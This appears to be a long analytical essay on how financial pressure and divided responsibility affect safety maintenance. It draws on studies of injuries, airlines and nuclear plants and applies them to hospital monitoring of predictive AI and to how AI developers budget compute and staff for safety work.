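Studies of accidents test whether financial pressure affects safety itself. Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from individual US workplaces between 2002 and 2009 with the accounts of the companies that owned them. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its injury rate the following year was higher by 5.6 per cent of the average rate. For injuries serious enough to keep someone off work for a day, the figure was 6.5 per cent. Both differences are larger than existing estimates of how much safety inspections that end in a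 fine reduce injuries.

Bad managers might run up debts and also run dangerous workplaces, so Cohn and Wardlaw studied three events that changed the cash available to some firms but not others: a 2004 tax holiday on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, and large swings in the price of oil. Injuries tended to fall at firms that gained cash and rise at firms that lost it, especially those with a lot of debt. The estimates imply that a one-standard-deviation increase in cash flow would reduce a firm's injury rate by roughly 8 to 12 per cent. Cohn and Wardlaw accept that each result could be interpreted differently, but it's hard to think of another explanation that would fit all three. However, the link between having more cash and having fewer injuries disappeared when they compared each workplace only with its own past.

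Injury rates reflect more than maintenance, because safety spending also covers training and supervision. Cohn and Wardlaw mention one case with a direct link to maintenance. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers, and the US Chemical Safety Board blamed it partly on a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) similarly reports that when companies broke the terms of their loans, creditors gained power over them and the resulting cost-cutting made work more dangerous for ordinary employees.

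Rose followed 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. An operating margin 7.6 percentage points (one standard deviation) higher was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents the following year. For an airline with the average record of the early 1980s, that would mean 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link became stronger when she compared each airline with its own long-run average, so it is unlikely to be explained simply by some airlines having managers who were good at both profits and safety. It was strongest for the smaller carriers, and the largest showed no clear effect. Rose suggests that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that inspectors may leave them less room to economise.

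Later research complicates this. Madsen studied data on 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 and found, according to his university, BYU, that they were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. An accident was 7 per cent less likely for every 10 per cent by which an airline's results differed from its profit goal. This fits the survey by Graham and colleagues fairly well, since a company that has nearly reached its target has the most to gain from a small saving. Madsen doubts that managers consciously trade safety for profit.

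High prices can also make work more dangerous. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* examined US metal mines when world metal prices rose. Injuries and safety violations increased substantially, because each hour spent on safety instead of production now cost the mine more in lost revenue. Events that gave mines extra cash without raising the value of their output reduced injuries.

A fast-growing AI company may resemble a mine during a price boom. It has plenty of money, but every engineer who repeats safety tests could be building something that customers are waiting for. Some of the resulting delay is reasonable, because K should include the value of the other work the engineers could have done. If a boom doubles K, the best interval for everyone rises by about 41 per cent. A hospital with a deficit, or a start-up short of cash, is more like the small airline.

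### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman describe how an organisation can neglect maintenance even when it bears all the losses and would save money by doing more. In their account, a team's output depends on the hours it works and on its capability, meaning how much it produces per hour. Improvement and maintenance raise capability, and skipping them lets it decline, but both effects appear only after a delay.

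Suppose a team has 100 hours a week to maintain an office agent and add to it. The figures below are invented, but the example follows the steps Repenning and Sterman set out.

| Stage | New work | Maintenance | Fixing failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal weeks | 60 hours | 20 hours | 20 hours |
| Before a product launch | 70 hours | 10 hours | 20 hours |
| Two months later | 60 hours | 5 hours | 35 hours |
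| Six months later | 55 hours | 0 hours | 45 hours |

Before the launch, the manager takes ten hours from maintenance, and the team immediately gets more new work done. Nothing breaks during what Repenning and Sterman call a grace period, so the shortcut looks harmless. Then the agent's notes fill up with contradictions, untested changes start to fail, and the team has to spend more time on repairs. It falls behind on new work and cuts maintenance further to catch up, which causes more failures. Eventually the team produces less than it did at the start and has no hours left for maintenance.

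Repenning and Sterman argue that managers in this position often learn the wrong lesson. In their example, a manager who thinks the staff are lazy puts pressure on them and sees the equivalent of six more hours of production per person each week. Two of those hours come from shorter breaks, and four come from skipped training and improvement work, which the manager can't see. The manager concludes that pressure is three times as effective as it really was. When output falls months later, it looks to the manager as if people have started slacking again.

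Their evidence on maintenance comes mainly from two companies. In 1991 the chemicals company Du Pont found that, relative to the value of its plants, it was spending 10 to 30 per cent more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, yet its equipment was running 10 to 15 per cent less of the time. After years of cost-cutting, its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. A team at the company built a computer model of the problem and turned it into a game in which employees ran a simulated plant. Players who cut planned maintenance did well at first and badly later, while the reverse was true for those who increased it.

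At the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20 per cent, while at 23 comparable plants they rose by 7 per cent. The time between pump failures grew by 12 per cent with each doubling of operating experience at the adopting plants, against 5 per cent elsewhere. The programme was not randomly assigned, so the plants that adopted it may have had better managers or more to gain.

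BP's refinery in Lima, Ohio, introduced the same game in 1994. Maintenance costs rose by 30 per cent in the first six months, as the model had predicted. Over time, the average time between pump failures rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents fell by three quarters. One team took two weeks and $5,000 to stop the refinery from burning off butane, which saved $1.5 million a year. Its members had known how to do this for eight years. These figures come from BP staff, who had good reason to present the programme favourably, particularly after BP announced that it would close the refinery, which it eventually sold for $215 million.

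Repenning and Sterman argue that firms can stay in this trap, despite losing money and facing competitors, because escaping makes things worse at first, and firms often abandon an improvement programme during that period. Even after Du Pont's programme had started to work, company-wide job cuts took people away from it. The researchers chose these cases to study in depth, so we can't tell from them how common the trap is.

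The trap applies to AI only where neglect creates more work for the people responsible. Old code that breaks whenever someone changes it creates such work, and so does an agent's cluttered memory if the team has to deal with the resulting mistakes. A badly calibrated hospital model may create no extra work for its developer, because the consequences fall on patients and nurses. The developer's engineers then stay as productive as before, so the vicious circle never starts, but there is also no growing backlog of repairs that could eventually lead a manager to look for the cause.

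### Two companies and one audit

When one organisation builds a model and another uses it, each can reasonably hope that the other will maintain it. Suppose a developer and a hospital that uses its model could each audit the model for $10,000, and an audit by either would save each of them $25,000. A company on its own would always pay for the audit, but each of these two would rather the other paid, because it would then save $25,000 without spending $10,000.

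If neither company can see what the other is doing, they may end up each skipping the audit 40 per cent of the time. A company that skips it then has a 40 per cent chance of losing $25,000, an expected loss of $10,000, which equals the cost of the audit. In 16 per cent of cases, nobody does the audit. If a third company, perhaps the supplier of underlying software, has the same choice and the same amount at stake, this rises to 25 per cent because each company now has two others to rely on. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma.

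Dividing the loss also lengthens the interval. Suppose patients bear half the loss and the two companies a quarter each. With the same K and a as before, either company acting alone would choose eight months. If they decided together, they would count half the loss and choose 5.7 months, still longer than the four months best for everyone.

Often neither the hospital nor the developer can do the whole job, because the hospital has the patients' outcomes while the developer has the training data and the ability to change the model. Suppose collecting outcomes would cost the hospital $15,000, and recalibrating and retesting would cost the developer $25,000. Neither step is useful without the other. A hospital that expects the developer to do nothing saves $15,000 by not collecting the data, and a developer that receives no data has nothing to recalibrate with. Both could be acting sensibly,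 even though they would be better off if they could agree to do the work.

Writing down in the contract who does what may not solve the problem, because some duties are harder to enforce than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom's reasoning about how to divide tasks between jobs applies here too. Both sides can measure downtime and slow responses, so a contract can easily set penalties for them. A duty to "monitor performance" is much harder to enforce if nobody can tell good monitoring from bad, and strong penalties for downtime could even draw the developer's staff away from monitoring. A simpler contract that gives one company both the outcome data and the whole job might work better than an elaborate one that divides the work.

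There is less evidence for this mechanism than for the others, and the studies of mines, airlines and refineries are barely relevant because those companies ran and maintained their own equipment. The closest support comes from the Google teams that left monitoring to a larger team, and from hospital interviews, where researchers have described a "responsibility vacuum". The Google example suggests that the problem can arise even inside one company, but it should be less serious for a bank that builds and runs its own fraud detector, if only because someone there is in charge of both departments.

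### Nuclear plants with profit-seeking owners

If these incentives alone determined how firms handle maintenance, nuclear power stations should have become more dangerous when private companies started running them for profit. In the late 1990s and early 2000s, many US states deregulated their electricity markets, and independent producers took over about half of the country's commercial reactors from price-regulated utilities. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

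Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared reactors that changed hands with those that stayed with the utilities, to remove industry-wide trends. Safety did not get worse at the reactors that changed hands, and she estimated that it improved. They had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions and fewer unplanned changes in power, and their workers received less radiation. They achieved this while generating considerably more electricity, as other researchers had found.

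Hausman argues that an unsafe plant loses money, because many of the things that cause accidents also cause shutdowns. Once built, a nuclear plant costs much less to run than a plant that burns fossil fuel, so in a competitive market its owner makes a large profit each day it runs and loses that profit each day it is shut down. The utilities that used to own the plants had less to lose, since regulators set their prices to cover their costs. Hausman thinks the new owners responded by improving their management and maintenance.

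Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the unplanned shutdowns after correcting what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The benefit of new ownership became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Hausman (2019) replied in a *Comment*. Even if Lei and Tsai are right, their results count against the claim that profit made the plants safer, but don't support the fear that it made them more dangerous. This is still a problem for the view that a firm will skimp whenever doing so saves money.

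Hausman acknowledges limits to her result. The most important risk is a catastrophe, but catastrophes are too rare to measure, so she has to assume that this risk rises and falls with smaller events. Limited liability also leaves owners with too little reason to prevent a catastrophe. Finally, her explanation depends on a strict regulator with the power to close an unsafe plant. Without that threat, an owner could have kept running a plant that needed repairs and collecting the profit.

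An AI system is most like these plants when the same failure both reduces the owner's income and endangers other people. That is true of the power company's turbine model, and of an agent that stops working when its memory becomes cluttered. It is less true of the hospital model, whose developer earns the same licence fee however poor the scores are, and may lose income by taking the model out of service for repairs.

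Hausman's last reservation is that the owner of a plant about to close might leave some repairs undone, because it has no future profits to protect. A nuclear plant's owner is in this position for a few years out of several decades, but a developer that replaces its AI model every year or so may be in it for much of the model's working life.

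## How much maintenance do organisations do on the AI they use?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they check at least some of their models after launch. It is harder to establish whether they check enough models, or check them often enough. Hospitals are a useful case because the US government pays for a regular national survey of their computer systems, which has included questions about evaluating AI since 2023.

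### What hospitals report

*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, a government brief by Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), reports that 71 per cent of US general hospitals outside the federal system used predictive AI in their electronic health records. The term covers any model that classifies patients or gives them a risk score, including older statistical formulas. The figure comes from an American Hospital Association survey, which is sent to the chief executive of every US hospital with a request that the person who knows most about health IT fill it in. Between April and September 2024, 2,253 of these non-federal general hospitals replied, a response rate of 51 per cent. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to adjust for the kinds of hospital that tended not to reply.

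Hospitals that used such models then reported what share they had evaluated with their own data or data from their wider health system. They could answer all, most, some, few, none or "don't know".

| What the hospital evaluated | At least a few models, 2023 | At least a few models, 2024 | All or most models, 2023 | All or most models, 2024 | Don't know, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% | 15% |
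| Bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% | 21% |
| Performance after launch | Not asked | 79% | Not asked | 58% | 18% |

Only about 3 per cent of hospitals said they monitored none of their models after launch, if Chang and colleagues counted the "don't know" answers in the total, as the figures suggest. Another 18 per cent didn't know. Someone else in those hospitals may be monitoring the models, but the respondent was supposed to be the person best placed to know.

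The share of hospitals that evaluated at least a few of their models hardly changed between 2023 and 2024, but the share that evaluated all or most of them for accuracy rose by 8 percentage points, and for bias by 13. Hospitals that were already evaluating some models seem to have started evaluating more of them. This counts against hospitals steadily neglecting their models, although the data cover only two years and the hospitals that responded were not all the same in both.

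Answers to the accuracy and bias questions are weak evidence of maintenance, because the questions don't specify when the evaluation took place. A hospital that tested a model once, before launch, could answer yes to both. The survey's examples of accuracy were sensitivity (the share of true cases a model identifies) and specificity (the share of other patients it correctly classifies as negative). A hospital could therefore answer yes without checking calibration, which is how well predicted risks match observed rates and is often the first thing to go wrong.

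The question about monitoring covers the period after launch, but not how often the hospital checks, what it measures or whether anyone acts on the result, so a hospital that checks each model once a year gives the same answer as one that checks every week.

### Where the lower figure comes from

Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026) gave a lower figure for monitoring in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of hospital AI governance. They wrote that only 58.1 per cent of US hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024. A reader would reasonably conclude that about four in ten did no monitoring.

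Their source is *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), which analysed the same survey as Chang and colleagues. Its 2024 figures for accuracy (70.7 per cent), bias (56.9 per cent) and monitoring (58.1 per cent) match the government's shares for all or most models. Huang and colleagues specify "all or most models" when they report accuracy in 2023, but not in their sentence on monitoring. The 79 per cent in the government brief also includes hospitals that monitored only some or a few models. Both monitoring figures describe hospitals that use predictive AI, so different denominators don't explain the gap.

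*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, another analysis of the survey, also counts a hospital as evaluating its AI only if it evaluates most or all of its models. Conteh and colleagues add that most of the hospitals that monitored their AI lacked continuous drift detection, but the survey had no question about that.

An earlier study led by Paige Nong used the 2023 survey and found that 61 per cent of hospitals evaluated their models for accuracy and 44 per cent for bias, according to the University of Minnesota's *Hospital use of AI tools analyzed for accuracy and biases*. These results are close to the government's all-or-most figures for that year but don't independently confirm them, because both come from the same data.

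The 58 and 79 per cent figures don't measure how many models go unchecked. A hospital that monitors six of its ten models is counted in the 58 per cent, and a hospital that monitors only one of its ten is counted in the 79 per cent.

### Accuracy and bias

If organisations put their effort where users would notice a failure, we would expect hospitals to check accuracy more than bias, because a doctor can recognise a false alarm but no single doctor can see that a model misses more cases in one ethnic group than in another. A hospital IT specialist interviewed for *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025) described how bias might go unnoticed. One nurse notices that a tool worked badly for a middle-aged Muslim woman. A few months later another nurse notices a similar case, and each thinks it is a one-off.

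The survey fits the prediction, since 71 per cent of hospitals evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy in 2024 and 57 per cent did so for bias. But the gap could also arise because bias costs more to test for. Suppose a hospital treats 200 patients with sepsis in a year, ten of them from one minority group, and its model misses three of those ten and 40 of the other 190. The miss rates are 30 and 21 per cent, but they would be nearly equal if the model had missed one fewer patient in the small group. The hospital would need several years of data, or data from other hospitals, to tell whether the difference was due to bias or chance.

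The gap also narrowed from 19 percentage points to 14 in a year, which is fast if it results from what users can see. Bias in medical algorithms had received a lot of public attention by then, and hospital managers may worry about a scandal even if no patient complains.

### Hospitals with fewer resources

The share of hospitals that evaluate their models varies much more by type of hospital than by whether the evaluation is for accuracy or bias. The shares below seem to count hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, since they average out to the national figures for those hospitals.

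| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2023 | Bias, 2024 | Monitoring after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 30% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 35% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 38% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 85% | 83% | 81% |

The national improvement in 2024 came from hospitals that belong to larger systems. Independent hospitals evaluated no more than they had the year before. Hospital size alone matters less. Of hospitals with fewer than 100 beds, 53 per cent monitored all or most models, compared with 65 per cent of those with 400 or more.

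Despite these gaps, independent hospitals could be doing as much maintenance as is worthwhile for them. Suppose a hospital system's own data team can audit a model at one of its large hospitals for $10,000, while a small independent hospital has to pay a consultant $40,000. The small hospital also has a quarter as many patients, so drift does less total harm. If the monthly loss to everyone grows by $5,000 each month at the large hospital and by $1,250 at the small one, the interval formula gives an audit every two months at the large hospital and every eight at the small one. An audit is worth doing only if the model will stay in use for about three months at the large hospital, but for more than eleven at the small one. If the supplier sends the small hospital a substantially new version every ten months, the hospital could be right never to audit between versions, provided that it tests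 each new one.

A shortage of staff is only a partial excuse, because a hospital that lacks the staff to check a model can decide not to use it. The calculation above also depends on the model being worth having. Nong told the University of Minnesota that many hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) describes a sepsis model used at hundreds of US hospitals. When researchers tested it at a large academic centre, it missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18 per cent of all admitted patients.

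For-profit hospitals report the most evaluation, which goes against a simple version of the theory, since they might seem to have the strongest reason to save on work that brings in no revenue. The 2024 sample included only 222 of them, and their figures for accuracy, bias and monitoring are almost identical, so a few large chains may have given the same answers for all their hospitals. Even so, nothing in the survey suggests that for-profit hospitals do less.

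The true national figures could be lower than the reported ones. Huang and colleagues found that hospitals that didn't reply were more often small, rural and independent. Weighting corrects for those characteristics, but a hospital that has neglected its AI may also be less inclined to answer a survey about it, and weighting can't correct for that. Respondents may also have overstated what they do.

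### The "responsibility vacuum"

Interviews give a better idea of what hospitals mean by monitoring. Owens and colleagues interviewed 21 experts for 30 to 60 minutes each: ten specialists in clinical information systems, five in law or ethics, three computer scientists and three clinicians. Nearly all knew that models get worse over time, and most could describe specific failures, which people had usually discovered by chance.

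The head of medical information systems at a major academic centre said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything". The centre then decided to check each model once a year, because something was better than nothing. A physician at another large health system described putting a tool into use and, at some later point, comparing its performance with the published figures. A computer scientist recalled a laboratory system, not an AI model, that produced wrong results for six months until a researcher noticed that the data made no sense.

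Owens and colleagues found no well-resourced, structured maintenance plan at any of the institutions, including large academic ones that build their own AI. This finding and a survey in which 79 per cent of hospitals said they monitor their models can both be true, because a hospital could answer yes on the basis of a yearly check or a later comparison with published figures. For the same reason, the survey doesn't disprove Abdelqader and colleagues' claim that most clinical AI tools are never systematically re-evaluated, though they give no data for it.

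The survey and the interviews also seem to conflict on who is responsible. In the survey, only 3 per cent of hospitals chose "none of the above" when asked who was accountable for evaluating models. Three-quarters named more than one body, and 38 per cent named four or five. Chang and colleagues compare this with good practice in banking, where front-line staff, a risk department and internal auditors each check the bank's quantitative models. But those groups have separate jobs. If four hospital committees are all accountable for the same job, each can assume that another is doing it, which is the volunteer's dilemma within one organisation.

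The interviews suggest that this happens. A machine-learning researcher thought that making sure deployment was going well was not a researcher's role, and that hospital IT teams were too burdened with old software to do it. Another computer scientist said that IT departments were "too busy keeping the lights on". Doctors are often the last safeguard, which a legal expert compared to sending off a whole football team except the goalkeeper.

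Owens and colleagues call the result a responsibility vacuum. They attribute it partly to strategic ignorance, the idea that an institution may benefit from not knowing about harm because it is then less likely to be held liable. Their interviews more directly support a simpler explanation, that hospitals put speed first. One interviewee said that people know "very well" about the bias in their models and then say they don't want to be left behind. That sounds like a choice to defer maintenance, like the one a mine makes when metal prices are high.

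Other interviewees described a lack of capacity. One said their institution can afford only junior engineers, who leave for better-paid jobs once trained and take their knowledge of the models with them. An outsider can't tell whether an audit was missed because nobody was free to do it or because managers put it off. The remedies differ, though, because a hospital with no engineers can't respond to a stronger incentive until it has found some.

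The 21 interviewees were found through personal contacts, academic websites and recommendations by other participants, and all did some academic research. They may be unusually aware of what can go wrong, and their accounts can't show how common the vacuum is. Some hospitals have more organised arrangements. *Hidden labor, monitoring, and exit burdens after hospital operational AI deployment* (Wang and Wang, 2026) cites reports on four predictive models and on 17 radiology algorithms for which staff had scheduled checks, dashboards and a procedure for reporting problems.

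Most radiologists interviewed for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* thought that a hospital that buys AI should share the job of monitoring it with the supplier. One objected to letting suppliers "mark their own homework". Two thought a supplier should compensate the hospital for the information the hospital's monitoring produces, for instance with a discount. Compensation could give hospitals a reason to collect outcomes for developers to use where they now have none. But a hospital first has to know who the developer is, and Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0 per cent in 2023 to 16.8 per cent in 2024.

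### Work that nobody has costed

We can't judge whether a hospital waits too long to do maintenance without knowing what a round of it costs. Wang and Wang looked for these figures in August and September 2026 and found very few. They reviewed 15 reports on 12 real deployments of AI in hospital administration, such as writing notes, scheduling and answering staff questions. For each one, they asked who did the extra work, what their time was worth, and what the hospital actually paid.

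The reports described the work in much more detail than its cost. At UCI Health in California, researchers counted 1,804 changes doctors made to AI-drafted notes from 200 appointments, but did not measure how long the changes took. A hospital group in New York listed training, integration and technical support among its needs, but the published summary gave no costs. Several reports mentioned licences, secure hosting and support staff, but none gave a complete cost of ownership. Hospitals rarely separated spending on AI from spending on shared computer systems.

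Correcting a draft note is part of using the tool, and a hospital can't easily postpone it. Keeping the tool's information up to date is maintenance. In one of the 12 deployments, a government hospital in Southeast Asia launched a chatbot for its staff in December 2023 and had people in each department upload and update its content in addition to their existing jobs. Use stayed low, other systems did much the same thing, and the hospital closed the chatbot in February 2025 after weighing its costs and benefits. A hospital that gets maintenance done this way records almost no cost for it, so its accounts understate K. The extra work falls on employees, who have good reason to put it off when their own jobs get busy.

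The best figures came from three hospitals in Taiwan that used a language model to help nurses write handover notes. Running the model cost between $1,871 and $2,464 a month, and it saved an estimated 474 to 981 hours of nurses' time. The hospitals did not count the value of those hours as money saved, because a saved hour reduces spending only if the hospital pays for less overtime or needs fewer staff. Similarly, an hour that an employee spends on maintenance, such as an audit, adds little to the hospital's spending but may leave a good deal of other work undone.

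AI doesn't always create extra checking. In a German eye department, senior doctors continued to review notes after an AI tool began helping to write them. Over 12 months, the change in the need for revisions did not differ significantly from that in a comparison group, and documentation became more efficient. Wang and Wang chose their cases because they contained information about such burdens, so we can't tell from those cases how often they arise.

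They found even less on the cost of retiring a system. The chatbot was the only direct evidence of a permanent shutdown in hospital administration, and the report on it didn't give the cost. In a related case, staff at several British hospitals reported logistical work after the removal of a tool that read chest X-rays, though only 21.4 per cent of those surveyed replied. If removing a system is expensive, a hospital may keep an outdated one beyond its planned life, which weakens the argument that maintenance isn't worthwhile near the end of that life.

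### How UW Health caught a failure

One of the 12 deployments shows what careful monitoring can find and how much work it takes. UW Health, a hospital group in Wisconsin, bought software from Abridge that listens to a patient's appointment and drafts the doctor's note. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* (Afshar, Resnik and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial run with 20 doctors and other clinicians, which began in June 2024 and covered 8,527 appointments.

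Before the trial, the standard form for a note automatically listed every diagnosis the clinician had entered during the appointment, including those attached to an order or a prescription. The list reminded the clinician to write something in support of each one. When UW Health introduced the AI tool, it simplified the form and removed the list, expecting the AI's summary of the patient's condition to replace it.

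Professional coders at UW Health, who check that the diagnosis codes used for billing match the notes, found that accuracy had fallen from 79 to 35 per cent. Some diagnoses appeared in the note but not in the official list. Others appeared in the list without support in the note, which might lead an insurer to refuse payment. In some cases a vague code had replaced a precise one, making patients look less seriously ill than they were. UW Health put an automatically updated list of diagnoses back into the form and retrained the clinicians, and accuracy rose to 80 per cent.

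The failure came from a change in the form around the AI model, not from drift in the model itself, so an audit of the model alone could have missed the problem.

UW Health also had an automatic alarm, but it would have missed the problem too. Every two weeks, a program checked for changes in how often clinicians used the tool, how long they spent on notes and how much they worked outside normal hours. In the four weeks around the change, use fell by about 7 percentage points and time spent on notes rose by about 26 minutes per eight-hour day, but both changes could have been due to chance. None of the three measures would have met the team's standard for starting an investigation. The team found the failure because people had read the records of 797 appointments.

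The coders spent 598 hours checking diagnoses, which at an assumed $50 an hour comes to roughly $30,000 for a trial with 20 clinicians. The next stage would involve 66 clinicians, and at the same number of hours per clinician, the checking would have taken nearly 2,000 hours. Afshar and colleagues judged this unsustainable and built a second AI system to do it. The system's overall scores agreed closely with the coders' scores, with a correlation of 0.97, but it found only about two-thirds of the individual diagnosis codes that the coders did. It made UW Health's monitoring much cheaper per note, but it would also need checking.

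UW Health had good reasons to look for this failure. Wrong codes reduce a hospital's income, so UW Health bore much of the loss itself. It was also preparing a clinical trial, with a team that included researchers and some of Abridge's own staff. The case shows that a hospital can catch a silent failure when it stands to lose money and has the people to do the work. It gives little reason to expect the same effort for a risk score whose errors mainly harm patients.

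Tools like UW Health's have since become common. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report that by 2025, 73 per cent of US hospitals used AI to draft notes from appointments. The share using any generative AI was 77 per cent, more than double the share a year earlier. Hospitals that used AI applied it to an average of more than nine of the 16 purposes in the survey. Richwine and colleagues measured adoption and did not report how many hospitals monitored these tools.

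## How do AI developers budget safety work?

Hospitals rarely know what it costs to maintain the AI they use. AI developers can more easily track what their work uses, because most of it runs on chips whose use they can log, but few of them publish the results. The most direct figure for safety work comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted in September 2026. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), Anthropic estimated that safety work took about 6 per cent of its computing for AI research and development in the week of 13 to 20 July.

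### What the 6 per cent covers

The 6 per cent is a share of research computing, which covers much more than training the models that are released. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024. About a tenth of that went on the final training runs of released models, and the rest went on experiments, artificial training data, basic research and similar work. At two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, final runs accounted for about 23 and 12 per cent respectively. Compared with those figures, 6 per cent for safety is not as small as it sounds, although the companies and years differ.

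The total leaves out the computing that serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) estimates from Anthropic's accounts that serving paying customers took no more than 27 to 38 per cent of the company's spending on computing. If research took all the rest, safety research used about 4 per cent of the company's computing.

The share also depends on what the company calls safety work. Teaching a model to admit when it doesn't know an answer makes it safer, but also easier to sell. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would count doubtful cases as work on capabilities, meaning what a model can do. Under that rule, the same week's work might produce a safety share below 6 per cent, and a company that wanted a higher share could count more of the doubtful cases as safety work.

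Safety's share of computing in a single week may not be typical, because AI developers do much of their computing in large bursts. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research computing in a week, six of them on safety. The next week it starts a big training run and uses 150 units, still with six on safety. Safety's share falls from 6 to 4 per cent, although the developer has not cut any safety work. Anthropic calls its figures a snapshot and expects them to shift if developers agree to slow down together.

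Anthropic's 6 per cent could be high or low for the industry, because other companies publish little to compare it with. Denain and Wu note that developers rarely disclose how they divide their computing, and they estimated the figure for OpenAI themselves. MiniMax and Z.ai revealed their research computing because they were selling shares to the public, but Denain and Wu's breakdown has no separate entry for safety.

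### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In 2023 OpenAI pledged to use 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then for work on aligning superintelligence over four years. It set up a new team to find ways to ensure that AI systems far more capable than people behave as intended.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with OpenAI's Superalignment team, that the team's computing budget had never come close to the promised 20 per cent and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's two leaders, had resigned earlier that month and written that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team after he resigned, and Leike went to work on safety at Anthropic.

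Even as written, the pledge was less generous than it looked, because it covered a share of the computing OpenAI already had. If a company sets aside 20 of its 100 units of capacity, and its total capacity then doubles every year, those 20 units are 10 per cent of the total after one year and 1.25 per cent after four. They would still do the same amount of work, but a reader who remembered only "20 per cent" would badly overestimate how highly the company prioritised them.

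Anthropic's 6 per cent and OpenAI's 20 per cent aren't directly comparable. OpenAI promised one team 20 per cent of all the computing the company had secured, while Anthropic's figure is an estimate of all safety work as a share of one week's research. Outsiders couldn't check either figure, and the public learned how OpenAI had treated its pledge only when people who knew the team talked to a reporter.

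### Counting people

Staff numbers are another way to estimate the effort. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) made what she calls a rough estimate of staffing at generative-AI companies. She suggested that everyone focused on making the technology safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which would be a few hundred people. She wrote in March that investment in safety roles looked negligible next to the money going into more powerful systems.

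Anyone counting safety staff has to decide who works on safety. An engineer who builds misuse filters for a product team may not have "safety" in their job title, while a safety researcher may spend half the week on work that makes the model more useful. A headcount also misses the work AI agents do, and Anthropic now considers AI's share of its research important enough to measure.

Maintenance, though, may depend more on the number of people than on the number of chips. A computer can repeat a safety test overnight, but someone has to read the answers, decide whether a change matters and persuade a product team to act on it. If the estimate is roughly right, the same few people have to study future models, test the next one before its release and maintain those already on sale.

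### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its October application to sell shares to the public, gives some reasons to expect more safety spending than an ordinary company would choose. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it has to balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose, the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit. That purpose explicitly includes maintenance, but the duty to balance these interests doesn't set a budget for maintenance or other safety work.

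New investors in Anthropic will also have little power to demand cuts. The founders will control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will generally elect a majority of the directors. Managers may still want to report good quarterly earnings, but shareholders can't easily replace the board for missing a target.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the rest of the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. On his reading, Anthropic wants to sound as much like a normal company as it can, and will not slow down unless the whole industry does. Companies write these documents to sell shares and avoid lawsuits, so the tone is weak evidence of what Anthropic spends on safety.

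Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. Constantin (2026) reports in *“I take responsibility”* that one of Amodei's examples was Anthropic holding back its Mythos model for four months.

Amodei also argues that responsible practices bring some of this money back. Many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular practice, he writes, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. If he is right, a developer that neglects safety loses staff and sales, and so bears a larger share of the harm than the law alone would impose. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for practices that recruits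 can see, such as a four-month delay that makes the news. It is less plausible for routine work, because few people will turn down a job over whether a company re-tested last year's model in March or June.

Lack of money is unlikely to limit Anthropic's safety work. By Mowshowitz's account, the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so chips are scarcer than cash. Gan quotes the filing's description of the company's computing as "a single, fungible pool", which managers divide among research, customers and internal use, and notes that demand has historically exceeded capacity. Suppose a safety test takes 10,000 chip-hours that cost $3 each. If waiting customers would have paid $8 per chip-hour, the test costs the company $80,000 in lost sales, not $30,000. Mines have a similar incentive to defer maintenance when metal prices are high, because they lose more in sales by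 stopping production.

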